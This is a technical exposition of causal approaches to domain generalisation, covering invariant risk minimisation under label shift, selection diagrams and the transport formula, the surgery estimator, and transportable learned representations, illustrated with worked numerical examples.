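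### What an invariant feature guarantees for prediction

For confounded descendants, if Z retains all of X⊥, then P(Y | Z) is the same in every domain and one head is optimal in all of them. Interventional invariance also holds. Nothing confounds X⊥ and Y, so setting X⊥ to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value.

In the anti-causal family, the optimal head can change, but only because of label shift. For a head g trained in domain d, Wang and Veitch give the risk in a new domain d′ as

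R_d′(g ∘ h) = E[ w(Y) · L(Y, g(h(X))) | D = d ], with w(y) = P(Y = y | D = d′) / P(Y = y | D = d)

where L is the loss on one example. The average loss within each class is the same in both domains, and only the weights of the classes change. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of diseased eyes and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. Its error rate is 6.5% in Clinic A and 9.5% in Clinic B. Since no label is more than three times as common in B as in A, the risk could at most triple.

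Wang and Veitch think that limited label shift is common in practice, and that a head trained on invariant features will therefore often be nearly optimal in a new domain. Its probabilities still need adjusting to the new domain's label shares. Editing a photograph does not change whether the patient has the disease, so P(Y | do(X⊥ = x)) is the rate of disease in each clinic.

That guarantee doesn't hold for confounded outcomes, because the label depends on U as well as on X⊥. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, in both books and electronics, and U is whether a review's readers are enthusiasts. Enthusiasts find 90% of detailed reviews and 30% of short ones helpful, while casual readers find 40% of detailed reviews and 80% of short ones helpful. Enthusiasts read 90% of the book reviews and 10% of the electronics reviews.

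| | Books | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| P(detailed) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(helpful \| detailed) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| P(helpful \| short) | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Whether a review is detailed does not depend on how upbeat its writer is, and this feature has exactly the same distribution in book and electronics reviews. Yet a head trained on book reviews misclassifies 25% of them and 65% of electronics reviews. Interventional invariance also fails, because adding detail makes a book review more likely to be helpful and an electronics review less likely to be.

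An additional assumption can restore a guarantee. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats the case where the effects of X⊥ and U on the label are additive. Under squared error, the best prediction is then a shared function of X⊥ plus the average effect of U. The best predictions for two domains can therefore differ only by a constant, and they are identical if the domains have the same average label. The review example violates additivity, because detail helps with one audience and hurts with the other.

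### IRM when label shares differ

Label shift also breaks IRM in anti-causal problems, because no single head is optimal in every training domain. Wang and Veitch propose a rebalanced version, which weights each example from domain d by P₀(Y) / P(Y | D = d), where P₀ is any fixed distribution of labels. After weighting, all domains have the same label distribution, so if they also share P(Z | Y), one head is optimal in all of them. Class-conditional invariance therefore implies the rebalanced constraint, just as sufficiency invariance implies the ordinary IRM constraint.

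Researchers who use IRM often balance the labels without reporting it. Wang and Veitch argue that this step changes the causal structure that the method assumes. They tested the claim on variants of the earlier two-bit problem of shape and colour, a stand-in for the coloured digits.

In the anti-causal version, the label comes first, and label −1 makes up 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% of the four training domains. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees 10%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the time in training, but 90% of the time in the test domain, where both labels are equally common. The best possible test accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

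In the confounded-descendant version, shape is drawn first, with the same unequal shares, and the label then disagrees with shape 25% of the time. Colour depends on the label as before. The table gives the trained network's output, whose sign is the predicted label.

| Shape, colour | Label causes shape: IRM | Label causes shape: rebalanced | Shape causes label: IRM | Shape causes label: rebalanced |
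|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

When the label causes shape, flipping the colour bit changes IRM's output by more than 3, but the rebalanced version's by only 0.08. IRM predicts 1 only if both bits are 1, which gives 42.5% accuracy in the test domain, worse than guessing. The rebalanced version reaches the optimal 75%.

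When shape causes the label, the ordinary version of matching is right, because weighting to equal label shares makes the relation between shape and label vary across domains. Before weighting, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Weighting lowers the agreement to 61% in two domains and 72% in the other two, and the network then learns to output 0 for every input.

The experiment isolates the causal structure well. Wang and Veitch used the practical version of IRM but avoided settings where its weaker constraint is known to fail by itself. In the original two-bit problem, both labels are equally common, and either causal direction produces the same data. Both versions of IRM then give the same predictor, so IRM's success there was not evidence of which structure it suits.

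### When the nuisance factor is on record

Wang and Veitch's conditions compare domains, so they can be used without measuring or identifying N. Veitch and colleagues studied the case where N is recorded for each training example. Their conditions look similar but compare examples with different values of N. If the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant feature is independent of N within each class. If the input causes the label and a hidden variable confounds N and the label, the feature is independent of N overall. Training data from a single domain can be enough if N varies within it, as when the lighting varies within one clinic.

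These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. In experiments, training with the penalty designed for the wrong causal graph made a model more sensitive to the nuisance factor.

Recording N can make a large difference. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments on real images of coloured digits, class-conditional MMD across domains reached 29.4% accuracy, no better than ordinary training at 30.9%. A class-conditional penalty that also used each digit's recorded colour reached 70.4%, close to the optimum of 75%. Much of the gap is probably because the domain label indicates colour only indirectly when digits are coloured similarly across the training domains.

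### Knowing which graph applies

A team must know the causal structure to choose a penalty. For retinopathy, that structure depends on whether Y records the disease or a grader's diagnosis. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the choice from data. Their method measures how far the current features violate each of the three equalities and gives the most weight to the one closest to holding. It picked the right family in at least 95% of runs on synthetic data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data from published causal networks.

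The results on images are less convincing. On PACS, the method selected class-conditional invariance when the held-out domain was paintings or sketches, and sufficiency invariance when it was photographs or cartoons. Changing which style is held out presumably doesn't reverse the causal relation between an animal and its picture, so the selection probably reflects which equality the features could most nearly satisfy. Statistical tests rejected all three equalities on every split.

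On coloured digits, where the label causes the colour, Behnam and Wang's method reached 45.2% accuracy, ordinary training 27.2% and IRM 21.3%. A method that always enforces class-conditional invariance, the right equality for this graph, reached only 10.3%. Every method did worse than guessing, and the gap between IRM and ordinary training is well within the variation between runs. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain. Knowing the right equality is evidently not enough if enforcing it during training loses the useful signal.

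The domains must also fit the definition, which excludes Example A, where the hospitals' mechanisms differ, and Example B, where a hidden condition confounds the pills and the disease. The definition also omits selection, which Kaur and colleagues treat separately. For example, a clinic might keep a photograph only if the eye looks diseased or the lighting is good, which would associate the eye's appearance with the lighting without any common cause. Wang and Veitch do not establish how often real shifts between domains have the invariant structure that their theorems require.

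## When does the effect of an intervention carry over to another domain?

Wang and Veitch's definition lets domains differ only in the distribution of one hidden variable. With selection diagrams, which are more general, researchers mark every mechanism that might differ between two domains, then use the graph to check whether an intervention must have the same effect in both. The check resembles the one for sufficiency invariance but uses a graph with fewer arrows, so an effect can stay the same even when every useful observed association changes.

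### Selection diagrams

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) consider a source domain, where researchers can run experiments, and a target domain, where they can only observe. Each domain has its own structural causal model, but the models share a causal graph. The selection diagram adds selection nodes, labelled S, to this graph. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's equation, or the distribution of its noise, may differ between the domains.

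When researchers draw no arrow from a selection node to a variable such as Y, they assume that the variable arises in the same way in both domains. If they know nothing about what the domains share, they must draw an arrow from a selection node to every variable, and experiments in the source domain then don't help in the target domain.

Suppose doctors want to apply the results of a drug trial in one city to another city. X is 1 if a person takes the drug (here X is a treatment, not a photograph), Y is 1 if the person recovers, and W is 1 if the person is young. The cities differ only in their share of young people, and age affects both recovery and, outside the trial, who takes the drug. The diagram has four arrows:

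S → W, W → X, W → Y, X → Y

Whether two variables can be associated depends on the paths between them, which may follow arrows in either direction. As before, conditioning on a variable blocks any path through it, unless the variable is a collider, meaning that two of the path's arrows point into it. A collider blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is conditioned on. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set in every distribution the graph can produce. In the drug example, two paths lead from S to Y: S → W → Y and S → W → X → Y. W blocks both, so recovery does not depend on the city among people of the same age group, with or without conditioning on their choice about the drug as well.

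### The transport formula

An intervention on X removes the arrows into X, so the check for an effect uses the diagram without them. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables W S-admissible if W and X together d-separate Y from S in this reduced diagram. The effect of X within each group defined by W is then the same in both domains. If the treatment does not affect W, averaging over the target's groups gives the transport formula

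P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | do(x), w) · P*(w)

where P refers to the source and P* to the target. The trial supplies the first factor, and ordinary population records in the target supply the second.

Suppose that 90% of the young and 50% of the old recover when everybody in the trial takes the drug. Half the people in the source city are young, but only 20% in the target city. Then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is

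source: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
target: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58

If the empty set is S-admissible, the effect is the same in both domains and needs no reweighting. Pearl and Bareinboim call this direct transportability. It holds, for example, when S points only at X. Doctors in two cities may prescribe a drug to different patients, but this doesn't change what happens when everybody takes it.

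The right formula depends on the causal graph as well as the data. Suppose that W instead records whether a person passes a language test, which has no effect on recovery but is related to age. Half the people in both cities are young. None of the old pass in either city, while all the young pass in the source and 40% of them pass in the target. The share of people with W = 1 is again 50% in the source and 20% in the target, and the trial again shows recovery rates of 0.9 for W = 1 and 0.5 for W = 0. The correct answer for the target is 0.70, because the cities have the same age distribution. The transport formula gives 0.58 because it uses the source's 50% recovery rate for people who don't pass. In the target, 65% of these people would recover, because many of them are young.

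In this diagram, the path from S to Y is S → W ← age → Y, which the collider W blocks unless we condition on W. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives the same kind of counterexample, in which a hidden common cause links the covariate to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any distribution of the recorded variables that fits the language-test graph also fits the age graph, so we could not determine which formula to use by collecting more data on these variables.

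If W is a biological marker through which the drug works, the weights must instead be the marker's distribution among treated people, P*(w | x), assuming that nothing confounds the drug and the marker. Suppose half the people in the target take the drug, and the marker responds in 20% of them and in nobody else. With recovery rates of 0.9 and 0.5 as before, the correct answer is 0.58. Weighting by the marker's distribution in the whole population, where it responds in 10%, would give 0.54.

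Domain generalisation uses no data from the target domain, so P*(w) is unknown. The formula then gives an exact answer only if the effect is directly transportable, and otherwise gives a range. In the age example, the effect in an unseen city must lie between 0.5 and 0.9.

### What completeness means

Researchers derive such formulas with the do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting probabilities. The first adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or removes an intervention. Each rule applies when a certain d-separation holds in a graph with some of its arrows removed. A derivation succeeds when no term contains both S and a do-operator, because each term can then be estimated either from the source or from observations in the target.

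Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that these rules are complete for effects of the form P*(y | do(x)), meaning that the rules can derive a formula for the effect in the target whenever the diagram and the available data determine it. If the rules cannot derive a formula, there are two models that fit the diagram and all the data but give different values for the effect.

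Their simplest example has a treatment X that affects Y, a hidden common cause U of both, and a selection node pointing at Y. In terms of the sleeping-pill examples, half the patients have a hidden condition, and exactly those patients take the pills. In the source hospital, a patient has lung disease if exactly one of the two is present, the pills or the condition. Two models for the target fit all the data:

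- A patient has the disease if both the pills and the condition are present, or neither.
- Every patient has the disease.

In the target hospital's records, each patient has both or neither, so both models imply that everybody has the disease. They also predict the same results for any experiment in the source. But if the target hospital gave everybody pills, half the patients would have the disease under one model and all of them under the other. No statistical method could determine from these data which model is right.

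Completeness is relative to the assumptions in the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, such as additive effects, can make more effects transportable. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct answer if the diagram is wrong.

### One test on two graphs

Let the variable that somebody sets be the feature Z again, and assume that it stands for something definite in the world, so that do(Z = z) is unambiguous. Sufficiency invariance and interventional invariance then require the same d-separation in different graphs:

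- Sufficiency invariance, P(Y | Z) the same in both domains: Z d-separates Y from S in the full diagram.
- Interventional invariance, P(Y | do(Z)) the same in both domains: Z d-separates Y from S in the diagram without the arrows into Z.

Passing the first test guarantees passing the second. Every path in the reduced diagram also exists in the full one, where Z blocks it. If Z blocks the path at a variable with an outgoing arrow on the path, it still does so after the arrows are removed. If a collider blocks the path because neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z, it also still does so, because removing arrows cannot give it new descendants.

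This guarantee applies only to a sufficiency invariance that follows from the diagram, and the equality in Example A was a coincidence. The hospitals differ both in who takes the pills and in how the disease arises, so the diagram has S → Z and S → Y. No choice of features blocks a direct arrow from S to Y, so Example A fails both tests.

In Example B, S points only at Z, but conditioning on Z opens the path S → Z ← U → Y through the hidden condition. Sufficiency invariance can therefore fail, as it did in that example. Removing the arrows into Z disconnects S from the rest of the graph, so the effect is directly transportable.

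*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (2022) applies the same reasoning to image classifiers. It assumes that the labelling process stays the same and that domains differ only in how images arise. Under these assumptions, P(Y | do(X)) carries over to a new domain, but P(Y | X) may not.

### Why the other two equalities carry no guarantee

A diagram implies marginal invariance if S and Z are d-separated without conditioning on anything, and class-conditional invariance if they are d-separated given Y. The table shows which equalities each of five diagrams implies. "No" means that the diagram allows a difference between the domains but doesn't require one.

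| Diagram | Marginal | Class-conditional | Sufficiency | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → Z → Y | no | no | yes | yes |
| Example B: S → Z → Y, with U → Z and U → Y | no | no | no | yes |
| Z → Y ← S | yes | no | no | no |
| S → Y → Z | no | yes | no | no |
| Example A: S → Z, S → Y, Z → Y, U → Z, U → Y | no | no | no | no |

The diagram Z → Y ← S guarantees marginal invariance but does not limit how much the effects can differ between domains, as in the example of book and electronics reviews.

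The diagram S → Y → Z fits the retinopathy clinics. Class-conditional invariance holds, but interventional invariance fails because the clinics have different rates of disease. This failure is mild because setting Z doesn't change the rate at either clinic.

This is the only way interventional invariance can fail when class-conditional invariance follows from the diagram. Suppose some coordinate of Z does affect Y, and S also affects Y by a route that avoids Z. The two routes meet head to head at Y or at a cause of Y, so conditioning on Y would make that coordinate depend on S, which contradicts class-conditional invariance. Cheng and Li's warning is therefore most serious when a team finds the equality in data, as in Example A, and has no diagram that implies it.

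### Setting only one coordinate

Sufficiency invariance guarantees a stable effect only if somebody sets all of Z. Suppose that Z has two coordinates and the diagram is

S → Z₂, Z₁ → Y, Z₂ → Y

Z₁ and Z₂ together d-separate Y from S, so setting both has the same effect on Y in every domain. Setting only Z₁ leaves the path S → Z₂ → Y open, so the effect can differ between domains. In the trial example, Z₁ is the drug and Z₂ is the age group. When everybody takes the drug in both cities, 70% recover in one and 58% in the other.

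The effect of setting Z₁ alone carries over if the other coordinates have the same distribution in both domains after the intervention, or if they don't change the effect of Z₁. Matching the marginal distribution of Z ensures the first condition when setting Z₁ does not affect the other coordinates. Matching is not enough if Z₁ affects them, because the domains may differ in how it does so.

### When observing is as good as setting

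A further condition connects the two kinds of invariance within a single domain. If Z and Y are d-separated in the graph without the arrows out of Z, then

P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z)

This is the back-door condition. Removing the arrows out of Z leaves only paths with an arrow into Z, such as Z ← U → Y. If all of these paths are blocked, the association between Z and Y comes entirely from the effect of Z. With covariates W, P(y | do(z), w) = P(y | z, w) if W blocks these paths.

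When the back-door condition holds in both domains, sufficiency invariance and interventional invariance each imply the other, even if the equality between domains is a coincidence. This equivalence does not apply to Example A because the condition fails in domain 2, where U causes both the pills and the disease. In Example B, the condition fails in both domains.

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, look for covariates W that are S-admissible and also satisfy the back-door condition. For a treatment X, such covariates give

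P(y | do(x), w) = P*(y | x, w)

so a trial in the source has to agree with ordinary records in the target. Their method compares the two kinds of data to find suitable covariates without knowing the graph. It must assume that confounding in the target never exactly cancels the difference between the domains' effects, since the equation would then hold by accident.

### The surgery estimator

Interventional distributions can also help with prediction when nobody plans to intervene. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a model that diagnoses lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K), which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ only in their prescribing habits:

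K → Y, K → A, Y → C, A → C, S → A

Conditioning on aspirin use opens the path S → A ← K → Y, and so does conditioning on pain, because pain is a descendant of aspirin use. The only stable observational distribution is P(Y), the overall rate of cancer, which uses no information about the patient.

Their solution, the surgery estimator, predicts from the distribution that would hold if aspirin use were the result of an intervention:

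P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) · P(C | Y, A)

Nobody actually gives or withholds aspirin. The calculation uses each patient's recorded aspirin use but leaves out the information that it carries about smoking.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A quarter of patients smoke, and cancer affects 28% of smokers and 4% of others, which makes 10% overall. Among people who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of others, and Hospital 2 does the reverse. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the probabilities of cancer are:

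| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed conditional, P(Y = 1 \| A = 1, C = 1) | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Overall rate, P(Y = 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The surgery estimate is the same in both hospitals and much more informative than the overall rate, but it is not the true rate among such patients in either hospital. It would be correct in a hospital that prescribed aspirin regardless of whether patients smoked.

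The general procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the selection diagram and list the mutable variables M, the ones that S points at.
2. Replace each hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow between the variables it affects.
3. For every subset V of the other recorded features, use an existing identification algorithm to check whether the training data determine P(Y | V, do(M)), and obtain its formula if they do.
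4. Fit each formula found in this way, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the source.

Every candidate is stable, because do(M) removes all the arrows out of S. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria prove that the procedure finds a stable estimator of this kind whenever one exists. They also prove that any stable conditional distribution can be written in this form, so the method succeeds whenever ordinary selection of stable features does.

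A more surprising case has the arrows M → B → Y, a hidden common cause of M and Y, and S → M. No conditional distribution of Y is stable here, and even P(Y) can change. The surgery estimator is

P(Y | b, do(m)) = Σ_m′ P(Y | m′, b) · P(m′)

Both factors on the right may vary between domains, but their combination does not, because averaging over m′ restores the hidden cause's distribution in the whole population, which is the same in every domain.

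The method can also handle a label whose mechanism changes, even though no stable conditional distribution exists for it. It then drops P(Y) and predicts from P(C | Y, A) alone, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the aspirin example, this gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. This figure is stable, but it assumes that cancer and its absence are equally likely beforehand, so it is a severe overestimate where the cancer rate is 10%.

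In simulations with a linear version of the aspirin example, only the surgery estimator was consistently stable. A competing method, which looks for features with a stable conditional distribution, wrongly selected all the features in 70% of 500 runs. Ordinary regression had lower error in domains close to the training domains.

Results on real data were weaker. Each test predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather in one season after training on the other three, in each of two years. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. Its average error was 34.7, slightly worse than ordinary regression's 33.9, and its worst error was also higher, at 54.8 against 47.7. The true causal graph is unknown, so the weaker results could reflect a flaw in the method or a mistake in the assumed graph. In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) acknowledge that researchers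 generally do not have a full causal graph, and offer a version of the method that does not require one.

### Three levels of stable distributions

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, place these methods in a hierarchy. They mark individual arrows as unstable and compare how precisely each kind of distribution can remove them:

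- Level 1, conditioning: P(Y | V) for some subset V of the features. The only way to avoid an unstable arrow is to choose features that leave every path through it blocked, which may mean discarding useful ones.
- Level 2, intervening: P(Y | V, do(M)). This removes every arrow into M, including any that are stable and informative.
- Level 3, counterfactuals: the predictor uses the value that a feature would have had if one of its causes had been different. This can remove a single arrow.

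In a linear version of the aspirin example, a level-3 predictor would subtract aspirin's effect from the patient's pain to get the pain the patient would have had without aspirin. Its prediction is the same as the surgery estimator's.

Level 3 helps when an intervention would remove a stable connection along with an unstable one. Suppose that a disease affects a test result B with a strength that varies between hospitals, and a stable hidden cause also links the two. Setting B removes both connections. The counterfactual result that the patient would have had without the disease keeps the stable connection, but it is hard to compute. In a linear model, it is B minus the disease's effect, so calculating it directly requires both the strength of that effect in the new hospital and the diagnosis being predicted. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that data may not determine distributions at the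 higher levels, and that counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations.

Every stable distribution at level 1 has an equivalent at level 2, and every stable distribution at level 2 has an equivalent at level 3. A team that finds no stable conditional distribution may therefore still find a stable interventional one.

### Stable does not mean best in the worst case

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that using all the available stable information can increase a stable predictor's worst-case error. In the paper's example, a label Y affects a mutable variable M, and a feature B depends on both.

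Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that clinics use two test kits. The good kit is positive for 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, while the bad kit gives random results. M is the choice of kit, which may depend on the patient's condition in a different way at each clinic. The surgery estimator predicts a 50% risk of disease after a positive result with the good kit, 1.2% after a negative one, and 10% after any result with the bad kit.

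A clinic could use the useless kit for every diseased patient and the good kit for every healthy one. The estimator's mean squared error there would be 0.104, whereas ignoring the tests and predicting 10% for everybody gives 0.090 at every clinic. Such a clinic is far-fetched, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

Liu and colleagues also give a graphical condition that rules this out. Using all the stable information is optimal in the worst case if Y has no direct arrow to any descendant of the mutable variables it directly affects, not counting those variables themselves. The test-kit example violates the condition because Y affects both the choice of kit and its result. When the condition fails, their method estimates the worst-case error of different subsets of the stable features and chooses the subset with the lowest.

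Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study domains that change because people react to the predictor. A driver who wants cheaper insurance might install safety features, which lowers the real risk of a claim, or choose a car in a different colour, which lowers only the predicted risk. They analyse a set of features called the stable blanket, which leaves out any direct effects of Y that people can manipulate and everything those effects influence. They give conditions under which predicting from this set gives the lowest worst-case error of any predictor, and show by examples that these conditions cannot generally be dropped. They also note that predictors chosen by methods based on interventional distributions need not be optimal in this sense.

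A model with good worst-case performance may also be less accurate in typical domains. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained two models on one season of the bike data and tested them on the other seasons. One used all the weather features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a data-driven search had selected as stable. The stable model's average error was 58, compared with 51 for the full model. But its errors varied less, over a range of 35 compared with 105 for the full model.

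## When does a prediction from a learned representation carry over to an unseen domain?

Selection diagrams describe variables such as age or aspirin use, whereas a network predicts from a representation Z = h(X) that may mix thousands of inputs. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) extends the theory to such representations. If the diagram is known, one can check whether the correct prediction from Z in the new domain follows from the training data. If the diagram is unknown, then under two further assumptions, the prediction carries over exactly when Z has sufficiency invariance across the training domains.

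### What makes a score transportable

The quantity to predict is the score in the target domain,

E*[Y | Z = z]

which is the average label among target inputs that the encoder maps to z. For a binary label, it is the probability that Y = 1. The team has data from the source domains and a selection diagram, and many different target domains may be compatible with both. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call Z transportable if all of these possible targets have the same score at every z. If two of them have different scores, more source data will not help.

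Suppose X consists of two binary inputs, and P(Y | X) is the same in every domain. Only the mix of inputs changes:

| X₁, X₂ | P(Y = 1 \| X) | Share in domain 1 | Share in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Let the representation be the sum, Z = X₁ + X₂. It has the same distribution in both domains, so a marginal matching penalty would be zero. But a sum of 1 can come from either input, and the score depends on which one is usually on:

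domain 1: (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.76
domain 2: (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.34

A third domain could have any score between 0.20 and 0.90, so the sum is not transportable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also plot the possible scores for a random example with four inputs. In that example, only a sum of 4 allows a confident prediction, and that sum occurs only when all four inputs are on.

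A random projection replaces the sum with Z = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, where the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. With weights of 0.7 and −1.3, the four possible inputs give 0, 0.7, −1.3 and −0.6. Each value of Z identifies one input, so the score is P(Y = 1 | X), which is the same in every domain. Two inputs could share a value only if the weights satisfied an exact equation, which has probability zero. The same holds for any finite number of binary inputs.

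Feature matching would select the sum, which is the wrong one of these two representations. The sum has the same distribution in both domains, whereas the projection equals 0.7 for 40% of inputs in domain 1 and 10% in domain 2. However, the projection is not a practical encoder. Predictions from it carry over because it discards nothing, but with 100 binary inputs it has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many to estimate a separate score for each.

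### Determined, constrained and free inputs

Most representations reveal some inputs exactly and others only partly. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call an input to a representation Z determined if Z always reveals its value, constrained if Z narrows its possible values without revealing it, and free if Z does not depend on it.

In one example, a representation maps nine binary inputs, X₁ to X₉, to two features. Z₁ is a randomly weighted sum of X₁, X₂ and X₃, and Z₂ is the unweighted sum of X₁ to X₆. Z₁ determines X₁, X₂ and X₃. Subtracting these from Z₂ leaves c = X₄ + X₅ + X₆, which constrains X₄, X₅ and X₆. The features don't constrain X₇, X₈ or X₉.

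Knowing Z therefore amounts to knowing X₁, X₂, X₃ and c. The augmented selection diagram adds c as a new node, with arrows from the constrained inputs. An existing transport algorithm can then look for a formula for the score, just as it would for recorded variables. In the diagram that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use for this representation, the formula combines one factor from each source:

P*(y | z) ∝ P¹(y | x₁, x₂, x₃) · P²(c | y, x₁, x₂, x₃)

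Suppose that in the first source, Y = 1 has a probability of 0.3 for these inputs. In the second source, the observed c occurs in 40% of cases with Y = 1 and 10% of cases with Y = 0. The score in the target is then 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.63, even though neither source has to have that score.

### Non-causal features can be worth keeping

Their main example has four positive inputs. X₁ is a cause of Y, X₂ is an effect of Y, and a hidden variable affects both Y and X₄. The first source may differ from the target in how X₄ arises, and the second in how X₂ arises. The representation has three features:

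Z₁ = X₁X₂X₃ / X₄,  Z₂ = X₁X₂ / (X₃X₄),  Z₃ = X₂X₃ / (X₁X₄)

Every feature depends on every input, but some algebra separates them:

X₁ = √(Z₁/Z₃),  X₃ = √(Z₁/Z₂),  X₂/X₄ = √(Z₂Z₃)

For X = (2, 6, 5, 3), the features are 20, 0.8 and 5. From these we can recover X₁ = 2, X₃ = 5 and the ratio X₂/X₄ = 2, but not the individual values of X₂ and X₄.

The diagram implies that

P*(y, x₂, x₄ | x₁, x₃) = P¹(y, x₂ | x₁, x₃) · P²(x₄ | y, x₁, x₂, x₃)

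To obtain the score, add up this product over all pairs x₂, x₄ with the right ratio, then rescale so that the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. Z is therefore transportable, although neither source on its own has the right P(Y | X) for the target. The cause X₁ is transportable too, but Z contains X₁ and more besides. Discarding everything except the cause would lose information that remains usable in the target. (The same product also gives P*(y | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), so a team with this diagram could simply use all four inputs.)

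Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared three predictors on randomly generated models with this diagram, measuring cross-entropy in the target:

- Pooled training, which predicts Y from Z using both sources together, was only slightly better than guessing and did not improve with more data.
- Training on the best invariant feature, X₁, did better.
- The transport formula, estimated with random forests and sampling, did clearly better still once there was enough source data.

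The third method had the true diagram and the others did not use it, so the experiment measures what that knowledge is worth.

A diagram can have several transportable feature sets with no single best one. In lecture slides, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with one source domain where {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃, X₄} are each transportable, but all four inputs together are not. Repeating this pattern in a diagram with 4m + 1 variables produces 2^m transportable sets that would each stop being transportable if any other input were added, so a diagram with 41 variables can have 1,024 of them.

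### When nobody knows the diagram

Without a diagram, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim rely on two assumptions. The first, causal mechanistic stability, is that all domains share a causal graph and that any mechanism that is the same across the sources is also the same in the target. Mechanisms that differ between sources may change in any way in the target.

They illustrate this with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer, then used in autumn. People turn on the lamp when it is dark outside. If their habit was the same in spring and summer, the assumption is that it will stay the same in autumn, even though the lamp will be on more often. If they instead used the lamp less in summer to save energy, the classifier should not rely on any particular habit in autumn.

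The second assumption, r-faithfulness, rules out coincidental equalities. For every representation Z, if E[Y | Z] is the same in two sources, that equality must follow from d-separation in the augmented diagram.

They prove that, given both assumptions, Z is transportable if and only if E[Y | Z = z] is the same in all sources for every z. For a binary label, this condition is equivalent to sufficiency invariance.

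If the score differs between two sources, the target's score is not unique, because causal mechanistic stability allows the target to be identical to either source. To prove the other direction, suppose the score is the same in all the sources but different in the target. Then an open path in the augmented diagram must connect Y to a mechanism that changed in the target. By stability, that mechanism also differs between some pair of sources, so the same open path connects Y to the difference between those two. By r-faithfulness, the score would then differ between them, which contradicts the assumption that it is the same in all the sources.

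Without a diagram, fewer predictions can be shown to carry over. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim imagine training on economic data from the United States and China to predict for India. Nobody thinks India's economy is identical to either, but causal mechanistic stability allows for that possibility, so a prediction carries over only if it would also be right for both. In the four-input example, the useful mixture of non-causal features is no longer transportable without the diagram, because its score differs between the sources.

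### Matching something else

Matched P(Z) cannot replace sufficiency invariance, even when the label is generated the same way in every domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show this with an example, given here with concrete numbers. Let U be a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Two measurements, X₁ and X₂, both equal U in the source, but in the target X₁ = U + 20 and X₂ = U + 40. In both domains, the label is 1 if X₁ plus a little noise is at least 50.

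The feature Z = X₁ − X₂/2 equals U/2 in both domains, so its distributions match. In the source, X₁ = 2Z, and the best rule predicts 1 when Z is at least 25. In the target, X₁ = 2Z + 20, and the cut-off should be 15. The source rule is wrong for nearly all target cases with Z between 15 and 25, which make up about 20% of the total. X₁ alone would have given the best rule in both domains, but DANN would penalise it because its distribution shifts by 20.

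Equal error rates across domains are not a substitute either. Risk extrapolation trains a classifier to have similar error in every source domain. Suppose that in two domains P(Y = 1) is 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.6 when X = 0, but X = 1 for 90% of cases in the first and 10% in the second. Always predicting 1 is the best classifier in both, with error rates of 13% and 37%. Equalising these rates would mean making worse predictions in at least one domain for no benefit.

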